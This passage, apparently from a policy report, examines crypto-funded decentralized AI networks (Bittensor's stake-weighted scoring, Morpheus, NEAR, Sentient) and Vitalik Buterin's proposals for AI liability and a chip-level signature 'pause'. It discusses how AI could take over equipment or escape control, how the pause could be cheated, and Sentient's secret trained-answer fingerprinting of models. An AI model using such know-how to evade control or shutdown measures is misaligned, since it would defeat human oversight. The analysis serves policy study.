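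SingularityNET held its own vote, and CoinGape's *SingularityNET (AGIX) Holders Endorses ASI Alliance* reported a "significant majority" in favour. The partners had planned for all three communities to vote, but in *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* (2024) Fetch.ai credited the approval to its own community and SingularityNET's. The results are poor evidence of support for decentralized AGI, because anyone who expected the merger to raise the token's price had a reason to vote yes. The new name did not fully replace the old one, and the Alliance calls the merged token FET in its description on DEX Screener, a site that tracks token trading.

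### How Bittensor pays for AI work

The partners explained how holders would swap tokens, but not how issuing tokens produces AI. Bittensor, a network whose token is TAO, has the most developed explanation. Lui and Sun, who both work at FLock.io, a company with a competing network, called Bittensor the largest decentralized AI project by market value in *Bittensor Protocol* (2025).

Bittensor's designers modelled it on Bitcoin, in which computers called miners race to solve a puzzle and the winner receives newly created bitcoins. The puzzle serves only to secure the network. Bittensor instead pays its miners for AI work, such as generating text or predicting the shapes of proteins. Any computer can instantly check the answer to a Bitcoin puzzle, but no formula can establish whether one paragraph is better than another, so Bittensor relies on other participants, called validators, to score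 the work.

Bittensor's work takes place in subnets, each a separate market for one kind of task. In March 2026 it had 128 subnets, with up to 256 participants each, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). Payment goes through five steps.

1. The blockchain creates new TAO every 12 seconds. It created 7,200 a day until December 2025 and has created about 3,600 a day since then, on the way to a limit of 21 million.
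2. It divides the new TAO among the subnets. Each subnet has had its own token since February 2025, and a higher average price for that token brings the subnet more TAO.
3. Miners carry out the tasks that validators set, under rules that the subnet's owner has written.
4. Validators score the miners and send their scores to the blockchain.
5. About every 72 minutes, the blockchain combines the scores and pays people in the subnet's token, which they can exchange for TAO. The owner gets 18%, miners 41%, and validators and their backers 41%.

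In the last step, the blockchain gives more weight to validators with more stake. A validator's stake consists of the tokens it locks up and any that other holders add in return for a share of its earnings. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* describes the weighting method.

Suppose a subnet pays out 100 tokens. The owner receives 18, three miners share 41, and three validators share the other 41. The validators are Ana, who has 45% of the stake, Ben, who has 35%, and Cleo, who has 20%. Cleo secretly owns Miner 3, so she gives it almost all of her points, much like the cheating validator in Taostats' explanation for the network's users, *Yuma Consensus*.

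| | Stake | Miner 1 | Miner 2 | Miner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's scores | 45% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Ben's scores | 35% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Cleo's scores | 20% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Highest score that at least half the stake supports | | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Total after cutting scores above that level | | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Tokens paid | | 21.6 | 14.0 | 5.4 |

For each miner, the software finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake gave or exceeded. Only Ana gave Miner 1 a score of 0.6, and she holds only 45% of the stake. Ana and Ben, who together hold 80%, both gave it at least 0.5, so the software cuts Ana's score to 0.5. It cuts Cleo's 0.9 for Miner 3 to 0.1 in the same way. It then multiplies each adjusted score by the validator's stake and adds the results, which for Miner 1 gives 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.40. The three miners' totals add up to 0.76,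 so Miner 1 receives 0.40 ÷ 0.76 of the 41 tokens, or 21.6.

Validators earn more if they back miners whom the other validators also rate highly. If the scores in the example stayed the same for long enough, Ana would receive 21.8 of the validators' 41 tokens, Ben 17.0 and Cleo 2.2. Cleo would receive only about a twentieth of the validators' tokens despite holding a fifth of the stake.

If Cleo instead has 60% of the stake, Ana 25% and Ben 15%, Cleo can set the level alone. The software then keeps her score of 0.9 for Miner 3 and cuts the honest scores for Miner 1 to zero. Miner 3 receives 35.0 tokens, Miner 2 receives 6.0 and Miner 1 receives none. Counting her pay as a validator, Cleo collects about 71 of the subnet's 100 tokens. The software compares validators only with one another, so the method rewards good work as long as people who score honestly hold most of the stake.

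Lui and Sun examined almost two years of payments, up to February 2025. Validators' rewards correlated strongly with their stake, at about 0.80 to 0.95. Miners' rewards also correlated with stake, at 0.50 to 0.80, but only weakly, at 0.10 to 0.30, with scores of how much validators trusted the miners' work. Those scores are an imperfect measure of quality because they come from validators. The network changed its rules the day after the data ended.

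The example has no customers. Bittensor can pay miners whether or not anyone wants their output, because it creates the tokens itself. In March 2026 TAO traded at about $345, which made a day's 3,600 new tokens worth about $1.2 million. Over a year, issuance at that rate would add about 13% to the TAO in circulation. Existing holders pay for this, because each of their tokens becomes a smaller share of the total. The price holds up only if enough people want to buy the tokens that miners sell. A subnet's income now depends on its token's price, so its owner also has to attract investors, who may care as much about a story about the future of AI as about the miners' output.

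### The projects' stated reasons

Founders have given four main reasons for building such networks. The first is access, meaning anyone can use AI or help build it. The second is ownership, meaning users and contributors have a claim on the system and its income. The third is censorship resistance, meaning no company or government can cut people off or control what they do with it. The fourth is safety, meaning preventing AI from doing serious harm.

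Illia Polosukhin argued mainly for user ownership of AI. He co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and co-founded the blockchain NEAR. Polosukhin (2024), in *User-Owned AI is NEAR*, wrote that he did not want to live in a world where "a few mega-corporations" control intelligence. The Swiss non-profit behind NEAR would pay for computing, data collection and ways to verify how a model was trained. Announcing a startup programme, NEAR claimed that user control would also "minimize the potential risks" of AI, without naming any.

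Sentient's founders include Pramod Viswanath of Princeton University and Sandeep Nailwal, a co-founder of the blockchain company Polygon. In *OML*, the project's main paper, Cheng, Contente and colleagues complained that a handful of people racing towards AGI make decisions that affect everyone, while millions of skilled developers have few chances to take part. They wanted contributors to own the models they help build and earn money from them. They also argued that a community should make the decisions about AI safety that closed companies now make according to their business and political priorities. This argument leaves open what the safety rules should be.

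Morpheus's main priority is censorship resistance. Its network rewards people for supporting AI agents that operate crypto wallets on a user's behalf. The project began on 2 September 2023 with a paper by three anonymous authors who used the names of characters from the film *The Matrix*. In the project's documentation, contributors base its economics on individual sovereignty and "anarcho-capitalism", the view that markets should replace the state. The page *Morpheus Is Freedom and Liberty For All* lists ten values, including that nobody should need an authority's permission to use the system and that nobody should be blocked from using it. None of the ten concerns the harm a user might do. Morpheus (2023) did warn users of the early software that the agent might "send your money into a black hole".

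Prime Intellect, whose co-founder Vincent Weisser later helped lead the d/acc day at Devcon, was mainly concerned with access. Its first plan (Prime Intellect, 2024) was to gather computing power from many suppliers, write software for training models across it and then train open models. The last step was a protocol, or shared set of software rules, for owning those models collectively and building "aligned AGI that benefits all of humanity". An aligned system acts on the intentions and values of the people it serves.

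| Project | Access | Ownership | Censorship resistance | Safety | Catastrophe named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Superintelligence Alliance | Wider access to computing | People own their data and AI | No bans or lock-in | "Beneficial" AI, without detail | None |
| NEAR | Tools open to all its developers | Main reason | No need for permission | Unnamed "potential risks" | None |
| Sentient | Models that anyone can download | Main reason | No hidden filtering by the provider | The community sets the rules | A few owners control the future |
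| Morpheus | Free use for everyone | Through its token | Main reason | Absent from its ten values | None |
| Prime Intellect | Main reason | Collective, through a protocol | Not stressed | "Aligned" AGI | None |

Sentient comes closest to naming a catastrophe, most clearly in its description on DEX Screener, where people trade its token. The description calls closed-source AGI "the most urgent risk of our time" because a few corporations could "lock the future into their hands". This is one of the two disasters that worried Buterin in 2023. The other was that AI itself could kill everyone, which none of the five projects mentioned when explaining its purpose. None discussed what terrorists might do with a capable open model.

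This omission departs from what the Alliance's chief executive, Goertzel, had written earlier. In 2012 he and Pitt accepted that a superhuman system might wipe out humanity, and they wanted its early self-improvement to be slow. In 2024 the Alliance announced that it had "eyes set on the horizon of ASI", with no condition attached. The announcement doesn't prove that Goertzel changed his mind, since a token merger announcement may not give a founder's full opinion, but it presented the argument without the earlier warning to people deciding whether to hold the token.

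The omission also affects the argument itself. Spreading control directly addresses the danger of a few people controlling AGI, but having thousands of token holders does not make a system safer if it escapes human control or helps a user make a weapon. In one case, decentralization makes the danger harder to contain. Under Morpheus' rule against blocking anyone, an operator who discovered that a customer was planning an attack would have no approved way to cut that person off.

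### Links to transhumanism and e/acc

SingularityNET is the most direct link between crypto and the older AGI community, because Goertzel led it and then the Alliance. Prime Intellect has a looser connection. Weisser had helped start VitaDAO, a token-funded group that supports research on ageing, a longtime transhumanist cause. Founders Fund led Prime Intellect's $15 million round in February 2025. Peter Thiel, who co-founded the fund, had been an important early donor to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. This kind of investment is weak evidence of shared ideas, since Thiel has backed people who disagree sharply about AI.

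The crypto-AI founders also invested in one another's companies. The backers of Prime Intellect's first funding round, which raised $5.5 million, included Ben Fielding, who runs Gensyn, a network for training AI on many people's computers, and Shivani of Nous Research, a startup that trains open models. Erik Voorhees, founder of the crypto exchange ShapeShift and a longtime libertarian advocate of Bitcoin, also invested. These ties help explain why several projects with different technology described the problem in nearly the same way.

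E/acc's influence is easiest to see at Morpheus, whose contributors took the name of their fundraising system, the Techno Capital Machine, from the "renowned philosopher Beff Jezos". E/acc's founders use the phrase for markets in general, but in Morpheus' *Techno Capital Machine* it refers to a system in which people deposit a token that earns interest, Morpheus keeps the interest, and depositors receive newly issued MOR, the project's own token. They can take their original deposit back. If people deposited $500 million at 3% interest, the project would have $15 million a year to spend on buying MOR and making it easier to trade.

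Morpheus reported deposits of more than $200 million in the first ten days and over $500 million in the following months. There is no sign in its documentation that Verdon, the man behind the Beff Jezos account, took part. Crypto developers seem to have added the token to e/acc's ideas themselves. Morpheus also differs politically from Goertzel, since it adopted the kind of free-market ideal he had criticized in the Extropians.

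Polosukhin mentions neither Goertzel nor e/acc in his 2024 statement, and his argument came out of his own work on AI and blockchains. NEAR adapted the open-source programming term "fork" in its slogan "We say, fork that future", which rejects a world in which a handful of companies own AI.

### Does the AI need a token?

A token is easier to sell if buying it seems to help keep AGI out of the hands of a few companies. Sceptics suspect that the tokens contribute little to the AI and that this argument mainly helps to sell them. *Toward Web 4.0*, a 2026 survey of AI agents and blockchains, cites the researcher Mafrur's finding that most AI token projects offer an "illusion of decentralized AI", with tokens that serve mainly for speculation. Most of the computing happens on ordinary machines outside the blockchain, which only coordinates the work and handles payments. The survey also reports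 that one of 13 projects with listed tokens accounted for about 90% of their total market value.

The point about computing is weaker than it sounds, because no sensible designer would train a large model on a blockchain, where every computer would have to repeat the work. The lack of evidence was a more serious problem. According to *Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), only a few of the projects it surveyed had published peer-reviewed work on their theory, and none had published tests of their systems' performance.

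Morpheus's payments are public, so they can be used to test the charge. *We built Morpheus a balance sheet* (2026), published by the newsletter Own Your Mind, found that the network had produced 63.2 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of AI output. Users had paid for 48,138 of them, fewer than one in a million, and newly issued MOR covered the rest. The newsletter holds MOR, so it had little reason to understate demand.

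People have to buy MOR and lock it up before they can use the network, which creates some demand for the token. But they can sell it later, and holders earn nothing from other people's use. In May 2024, The Block's *Searching for Alpha* (2024) valued all the MOR that will ever exist at about $5 billion, which works out to about $119 per token. In June 2026 the price was $2.09, according to DefiLlama's *MorpheusAI*.

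The projects reply that open work needs funding and that tokens can provide it. Morpheus' 2023 paper pointed to Bitcoin and Ethereum, where competition for scarce tokens had kept people running the infrastructure for years. In late 2024, Polosukhin launched a research centre to build a model with 1.4 trillion parameters and declared in *NEAR AI Launches Research Hub to Build the Next Frontier AI Model* that "Open Source is broken". He argued that the next generation of leading models would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, which volunteers could not pay. ForkLog, a crypto news site, reported that NEAR planned to raise about $160 million by selling tokens. Contributors of data or computing would receive a guaranteed share of the model's later income, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *User-Owned AI*.

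Open models needed funding because they depended so heavily on a few large companies, and crypto investors were willing to provide it. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the crypto investment firm Paradigm had provided almost all of a $50 million round for Nous Research, in a deal that valued Nous's token at $1 billion.

But an open developer can also raise money without a token. Prime Intellect's plan of April 2024 included collective ownership and rewards for contributors. Ten months later, *$15M to Build The Open Superintelligence Stack* (2025) announced the company's $15 million round without mentioning either of these or a token. The company later raised $130 million more from investors including the chip companies Nvidia and Intel, according to Intel Capital's *Prime Intellect Raises $130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*. Ordinary investors expect a return too,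 so this route brings back the private ownership that the original plan was meant to replace.

Selling tokens only postpones the need for paying customers. A project that promises token holders a share of a model's income has to sell access to the model, and people rarely pay for one they can download and run for free. Both NEAR and Sentient dealt with this by limiting openness. NEAR planned to run its model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't read, so that many companies could offer the model to customers without seeing its weights.

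Sentient would let people download the model but charge companies that offer it to the public. Before release, developers train the model to give particular answers to secret questions. A company that hosts it must put down a deposit and request permission for each query. Inspectors pose as customers and ask a secret question. If the model gives the trained answer and the company has no record of permission, the company can lose its deposit. The method cannot catch someone who runs a copy privately. This limits its value for safety, because Cheng and colleagues also wanted owners to be able to restrict models to safe and ethical uses. Under Sentient's scheme, a company would need permission to offer the public its own fork of the model, while under NEAR's nobody could make a fork outside the sealed hardware.

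## Buterin on liability and a hardware pause, 2025–2026

The founders of these crypto-AI networks said little about what people should do if AI itself became dangerous. Critics in the AI safety movement had been pressing Vitalik Buterin on that point since he proposed d/acc, his programme of speeding up technologies that favour defence and spread power. In *d/acc*, published on 5 January, Buterin (2025) called their objection the most compelling argument against his earlier essay. The argument is that if strong AI is half a century away, people have time to build air filters, vaccines and secure software. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence comes three years later, they don't, so governments also have to slow the dangerous work, even if that upsets powerful people.

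Buterin conceded that he had offered only "vague appeals" against building risky superintelligence. He thought superintelligence might take anywhere from five to fifty years, but considered which regulation he would support if the risk were high and only five years remained. He favored legal liability and, if that proved too weak, a way to switch off most of the world's AI computing for a year or two.

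### Two problems with existing rules

Buterin's first concern was that regulators tend to write rules for existing technology. He did not accept that SB 1047, the Californian bill on large models that Governor Newsom had vetoed, threatened open source, since its cost thresholds exempted all but the most expensive models. He objected to the thresholds because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just trained a model close to the best available for about $6 million, far below the bill's $100 million. Newer models such as OpenAI's o1 also did more of their computing when answering questions, which a limit on training costs misses. The $6 million understates the model's full cost, because it covered only the final training run and not the research that led up to it. The figure still supports his point, since the bill also counted only the cost of training.

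The other problem was that Buterin thought militaries were the most likely cause of a superintelligence disaster. He wrote that over the past half-century they had shown themselves willing to do frightening things with biology, and that they make mistakes easily. The Soviet military laboratory that released anthrax over Sverdlovsk in 1979, killing at least 66 people, fits that description. Governments that pass AI safety laws will normally exempt their armed forces and the companies that work closely with them. But in 2025 private companies were building the most capable models, and a military that wanted one would probably have had to get it from them, so rules for companies could still reduce the military danger unless governments exempted those companies too.

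### Who should pay for the damage

Under liability rules, people can build or use AI without asking permission, but victims can sue whoever is responsible for harm. Buterin liked this approach because a court does not need a list of dangerous models, which would go out of date. The difficulty is deciding whom victims should be able to sue.

Buterin thought that making users liable gave the best incentives, because users decide exactly what they do with a system. People who have to pay for an AI's mistakes will prefer a tool that follows their instructions to one that acts by itself. He wanted developers to build the first kind anyway, and compared it to a "mecha suit", a robot suit that a person wears and steers. If victims sue users, companies also have less reason to protect themselves by closing their models, checking customers' identities or refusing to serve whole regions.

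Many users could not pay for a catastrophe. Suppose a small firm runs an AI agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, so removing the risk is worth up to that amount to society. But if the firm has only $50 million to lose, its own expected loss is $5,000 a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on safety. Buterin replied that an AI developer's average customer is big enough to be worth suing, so developers would still try to sell products that kept their customers out of court. But he accepted that somebody with more money should share the responsibility.

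Deployers, which offer an AI as a service, and developers, who build it, were two candidates for liability. Both are easy to find and have a lot of influence over how safe a model is. Buterin thought the most powerful models would probably be closed, so he gave little weight to the usual objection that open models may have no deployer and that their developers cannot control what other people do with them. He described the principle as a "tax" on control. People could build things they don't control, but those who keep control would have to use part of it, 20% in his example, for purposes set by law. A court could therefore expect more of a company that keeps its model on its own servers than of a developer who has published the weights.

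This gives companies an incentive to release a dangerous model to everyone, since they could shed some of their liability for it that way. The effect is small as long as open models are weaker than closed ones. In July 2026 they were still weaker at hacking, at least. British and American government institutes reported that month that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of offensive ability. The leading closed American models averaged 76.2%, according to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*.

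Buterin's least familiar idea was to make the owners and operators of equipment liable if an AI takes it over, for example by hacking, and uses it to do something catastrophic. A hospital, a data centre or a laboratory that prints DNA would then have a reason to secure its machines, whoever had built the AI. He thought this would motivate people worldwide to do the tedious defensive work that d/acc needs. It would also punish the victims of break-ins, many of whom could not pay the damages. Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy, since insurers can charge careless owners more.

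Buterin acknowledged that liability does not reach militaries and others who are above the law.

### A pause built into the chips

As a stronger measure, Buterin wanted the world to be able to impose a "soft pause", cutting its available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. He argued that a year of wartime effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency. Governments and manufacturers would build the switch for the pause beforehand and use it only if near-superintelligent AI began to do things that risked a catastrophe.

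Others had already suggested making owners register AI hardware and verifying its location. Buterin described a more advanced method that relies on digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.

1. Manufacturers would add a trusted component to every AI chip built for industrial use, but not to consumer hardware.
2. Each week, three major international bodies would each issue a signature. At least one of the three would have no military ties.
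3. The component would check for all three signatures, and the chip would stop working if any was missing.

The same signatures would work on every chip, so the three bodies could not stop most users while letting a favoured company or army carry on. Buterin added that the chips could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, so that the bodies could not privately pass them to one government during a pause. This all-or-nothing rule was his answer to the military problem. Officials could add exceptions to a legal shutdown order one at a time, but military chips with the lock would need the same signatures as civilian ones.

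Buterin expected the scheme to hold up better over time than SB 1047. He argued that AI quality had depended heavily on computing power through several generations of the technology, most of all when a method was new. Cutting computing power by a factor of 10 to 100 might therefore decide whether people could stop a runaway AI in a fast conflict. He thought the switch would burden developers very little until such a conflict.

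Buterin disliked one-sided limits on computing and thought any limits should apply to everyone equally. He said American export controls on chips are based on the assumption that one's own side can be trusted and the other cannot. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then make China sign an agreement limiting its computing. Buterin thought this plan could combine the dangers of a race with those of central control.

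### Where the pause could fail

The locks would spread slowly because Buterin's scheme covers only newly made chips. If the world's stock of AI computing doubled every year, every new industrial chip had a lock, and nobody retired old ones, half of all computing would still be unlocked after one year and a quarter after two. The locks would cover 90% of computing during the fourth year and 99% during the seventh. That is too late for much of the five-year timeline Buterin had set himself, unless registration and inspections also covered the older machines.

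Governments would also have to get every maker of advanced chips to take part. This would be much easier because a few companies dominate the supply, a dependence that e/acc co-founder Guillaume Verdon had complained about. But China is building its own chip industry, so the plan would need the Chinese government's consent. Any government could still cheat by ordering unlocked chips for its army. Buterin relied on random inspections to catch this.

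The effect of a pause also depends on who holds the remaining chips. If the world had 10 million advanced chips, a 90% cut would leave a million. Those would do little for anyone if they were scattered among millions of home computers, but a single government holding them could still train a very large model while everyone else waited. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin described the worst case as a sudden leap, in which whoever first finds a major improvement uses it to find all the others before anyone else. If one large participant cheated, a pause could produce the monopoly it was meant to prevent. Projects that train models on scattered consumer machines, as some crypto networks hope to do, would also weaken a pause by making scattered chips useful.

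More efficient training could also offset the cut. In 2023 Jeremy Howard put the cost of a leading model at about $100 million, roughly 17 times DeepSeek's $6 million. Savings on that scale would more than cancel a 90% cut in computing, but not a 99% cut.

Buterin left out consumer hardware because he did not want spy chips or kill switches in people's laptops. He expected the nuisance of going online every week for a signature to discourage governments from extending the scheme to home computers. That protection looks weak, because most phones and laptops are online every day and their owners might never notice the check.

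Buterin admitted that liability and the hardware pause both have holes and can only be temporary. He wrote that whatever a supercomputer can do today, a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years. People would have to use the time to block the ways an AI might take over: hacking computers, releasing an engineered plague, and persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another. These correspond to d/acc's cyberdefence, biodefence and info-defence.

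Since nobody can easily sell such protection, Buterin also proposed a way to pay for it, called "deep funding". Each juror would compare two projects, saying which had contributed more to a particular result and by how much. Jurors would not have to estimate a project's worth to humanity, which people do badly. In one well-known study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. Competing AI models would estimate the comparisons that jurors had no time for, and the final allocation would use the combination of models that best matched the jurors' answers. This might spread defensive money more fairly, but donors would still have to supply it.

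### Who holds the switch

E/acc's founders have treated calls to slow AI as bids for power from the beginning. In March 2023, well before Buterin proposed a pause, Verdon said that people who want to slow things down "just want top down control", according to *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*. His interview on the podcast Manifold has chapters titled "Doomers Power Centralization" and "Accelerate or Die". Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist who wants AI to be widely available but does not speak for e/acc, made a related point about safety measures in general. He argued in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that the proposed solutions are "themselves a risk factor for totalitarianism or concentration of power".

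Critics could call Buterin's design a central kill switch, and in a plain sense it is one, because three organizations could stop nearly all the world's large-scale AI. His earlier worry that factions could capture whoever enforces a pause applies to these organizations too. His all-or-nothing rule does remove the most tempting abuse, cutting off a rival while keeping one's own machines running, because a faction that misused the switch would also lose its own AI.

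Requiring all three signatures nevertheless gives each body a veto. One of them could threaten to shut down the world's data centres unless governments met an unrelated demand, or could cause a shutdown by accident. If each body had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to sign in any given week, the chance of at least one unplanned shutdown in a year would be about 14%. If any two of the three signatures were enough, that chance would fall to about 0.02%, and no single body could force a shutdown. But two bodies could then keep everything running even if the third had seen a real danger. Buterin chose the version that makes a shutdown easier, which makes sense if failing to stop would be the worst mistake.

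Soon after the essay appeared, a reader raised a more practical objection. According to Coinlive, the reader called the pause naive without military enforcement and said such enforcement would clearly never happen. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting, but said that almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult to some degree. His reply did not include a way to bring the pause about. Chips could enforce a pause by themselves only if manufacturers had fitted them with the locks, and getting a reluctant great power to allow that might require force.

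### Decentralization without defence

In his 2025 essay, Buterin also criticized people on his own side. He wrote that some wanted "e/acc, but decentralized", and that a few of them used the d/acc label while describing their focus as "OFFENSE". Others were more moderate in their enthusiasm for "decentralized AI" but, in his view, paid too little attention to defence.

Buterin granted that decentralizing AI might prevent a worldwide dictatorship by whichever group its supporters feared. But he argued that where attack is easier than defence, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe, and eventually someone offers to protect them and stays in charge permanently. By this reasoning, decentralized AI without defence could lead to centralization. He added that decentralizing AI gives no good answer to the possibility that humans as a whole lose power to AIs.

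Buterin thought it equally mistaken to want defence without decentralization. He cited the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that COVID-19 spreads through the air, as a central authority that was itself a source of danger. He also rejected a general slowdown of technology, partly because whoever cheats most would get ahead. He wrote that the success so far of efforts to limit nuclear weapons showed that restraint can work for a time, but not for ever. This helps explain why he wanted a pause of one or two years rather than a permanent ban.

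The crypto projects in the table are the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, NEAR, Sentient, Morpheus and Prime Intellect, judged by the reasons they gave for their work in 2023–2025. Goertzel's row gives the position he took with Joel Pitt in 2012.

| | Is the risk of extinction real? | May developers publish weights? | Is any pause acceptable? | Who would enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E/acc (Verdon) | He declines to estimate it and thinks authoritarian control much likelier | Yes | No | Nobody. He relies on markets and on liability for deployers |
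| Crypto-AI projects | Their stated reasons do not mention it | Mostly yes, though Sentient charges hosts and NEAR would seal its model | They propose none | Nobody. Morpheus rejects blocking any user |
| Goertzel | Yes, and no method can rule it out | Yes, he preferred open development | He doubted bans, but wanted AI's early self-improvement to be slow | The developers themselves, with wide human involvement |
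| D/acc (Buterin) | Yes, about 10% in 2023 and 8–9% in 2024 | Yes, and since 2026 he has backed leaving out advanced hacking skills | Yes, for one to two years at a critical moment | Three international bodies, through locks in industrial chips |

All four want to keep control of AGI out of a few hands, and most of their disagreement over a pause follows from the extinction estimates in the first column. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely sees a body with the power to stop AI as a danger with no benefit, while someone who puts the risk at 8% may accept a limited version of that body. Naam, who also prefers many AIs, has said he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction.

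### Buterin's position in 2026

In December 2025, the American senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new AI data centres. Buterin's reply on X, reposted by energys@Brenda (2026) in *Vitalik*, listed arguments on both sides. His arguments in favour were "slowdown gud" and the chance to start separating the largest clusters from ordinary people's hardware. Against it, he argued that companies could easily get round a moratorium and that a "pause button" would be more useful. The moratorium and the pause button conflict slightly, because the pause button's hardware locks spread only as people install new chips.

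In February, Buterin wrote that both Ethereum and his view of how to reach AGI were about choosing a direction instead of "undifferentiated acceleration", according to Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026). In *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, published on 25 March, Buterin (2026) wrote that he wanted to avoid big AI companies' vision of automating everything as fast as possible in "cubic-kilometre data centres" that all probably run the same thing. He understood why this makes many people uneasy.

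On the same day, a podcast from Andreessen's firm released a debate between Buterin and Verdon. *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), from a16z crypto, runs for 98 minutes, about eight of them on whether people should slow AI down. The hosts summed up e/acc as the view that progress is the only path forward, and d/acc as the view that we must accelerate carefully "or risk losing control". One host, Eddy Lazzarin, is a16z crypto's chief technology officer. *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a16z's April repost of the debate, also lists an episode of his titled "The Case Against an AI Pause".

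The crypto-press article *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?* attributes to Verdon the argument that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than regulation can concentrate it. It adds that slowing down to build safeguards could let less scrupulous developers pull ahead, and that blockchains and token votes do nothing about the few companies that make and own the chips. The article mixes its writer's comments with the speakers' views, so it is weak evidence of Verdon's exact position. The point about chips is fair against the token projects but applies less to Buterin's pause, which acts on the chips themselves.

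By the summer, calls for a slowdown had become more common. On 9 July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. Two days later, Buterin wrote on X about the disagreement between people who expect superintelligence before 2040 and those who see AI as an ordinary technology. The Russian state broadcaster RT reported in *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios ante el avance* (2026) that he said he did not know which side was right. He remained open to slowing or pausing AI if circumstances justified it, but worried about plans that would leave control with a few governments or large companies. He recommended work that would be useful either way, such as better cryptography and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what its designers intended.

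He also suggested that the two sides agree in advance on signs that AI has become dangerous, such as a severe economic crisis or a large-scale security threat. This fills a gap in the 2025 scheme, which let three bodies stop the chips but didn't specify when they should. Signs agreed on early are harder to reinterpret under pressure, but some could come too late, because a hostile AI might not cause an economic crisis first.

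In October, Buterin supported Moonshot's decision to leave advanced hacking skills out of the training data for Kimi 3.1, the successor to K3. He argued that restricting what a model can do is much less bad than restricting who may use it. According to iProUP, he feared a society with identity checks for every use of AI and second-, third- or fourth-class access based on people's credentials and nationality. He wanted the world to have as much time as possible to fix old code before the strongest cyberattacks arrived. In September, he had said that about 90% of his wealth was in effect a bet that AI would not destroy the security of cryptocurrency.

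Leaving skills out suits open weights, because a developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing it. The protection is incomplete, since anyone with suitable data and enough computing can train the missing skills back in. It also depends on the developer, and Moonshot made this choice for all its users without giving anyone outside the company a vote.

On 1 December, EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* reported his objections to what he called "Plan C", in which safety-minded laboratories race ahead of less trusted rivals, push for a worldwide halt and later share the gains. The plan resembles the Aschenbrenner strategy that Buterin had rejected in 2025, with laboratories in place of the United States. Buterin argued that it works only if the leading laboratory can align a powerful system and control it throughout a race. If several laboratories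 adopted the plan, each might see the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat, and they would race one another while all claiming to protect the public. He added that the big laboratories' plans for sharing the gains focus on their own countries and include nothing enforceable for the rest of the world.

For the most powerful models, Buterin suggested a "transparent sandbox", which would physically divide the weights among several jurisdictions so that no organization held a complete set. Like the three signatures, this would require several parties to cooperate to run the system. Any one host could shut the model down. The model would also be slow, because computers in different countries would have to exchange data to produce each answer. Buterin also expressed sympathy for laboratories that publish their weights, which anyone can then run without asking other holders. He suggested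 that employees who think frontier work is too dangerous resign and explain publicly why, an approach he called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness".

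## The centralization charge in Washington, 2025–2026

When Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, people who had accused AI companies of using safety to build a monopoly gained the power to act on it. Andreessen had backed Trump's campaign. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and co-host of the podcast *All-In*, became the White House "AI and crypto czar". Sriram Krishnan, whom Buterin had thanked for comments on his first d/acc essay, left Andreessen's firm and became a White House adviser on AI. Vice President JD Vance repeated the charge in Paris that February, telling other governments that when large incumbents request safety rules, they should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the incumbents.

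### Open models as federal policy

The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page lists encouraging open-source and open-weight AI as one of 15 headings under the plan's first goal, faster innovation. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gives several reasons for encouraging open models. Startups can build on them without depending on a closed provider, businesses and governments can avoid sending sensitive data to an outside company, and academics need access to weights for rigorous experiments. Howard had made similar points in 2023.

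The plan also supported open models for reasons of national power. Officials expected them to become global standards in some areas of business and research, so they wanted the leading ones to be American and "founded on American values". Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called this support unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared. If American open models became the global standard, their weights would be widely distributed, but American companies would still decide what to develop next.

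The practical measures mostly concerned computing. Officials wanted to develop spot and forward markets, where a startup could buy computing for a short period instead of signing a long contract with a large cloud company. At $2 per chip per hour, a startup that needed 1,000 chips for six weeks would pay about $2 million, compared with about $53 million for a three-year contract. The plan also called for giving researchers more access to private companies' computing and models, but it let each developer decide whether to publish its models' weights.

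This was a smaller change than the rhetoric suggested, because a 2024 Commerce Department report had already recommended that the government leave open weights unrestricted for the time being. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models* described the report as far more positive about open models than Biden's executive order, but less able to set the government's agenda.

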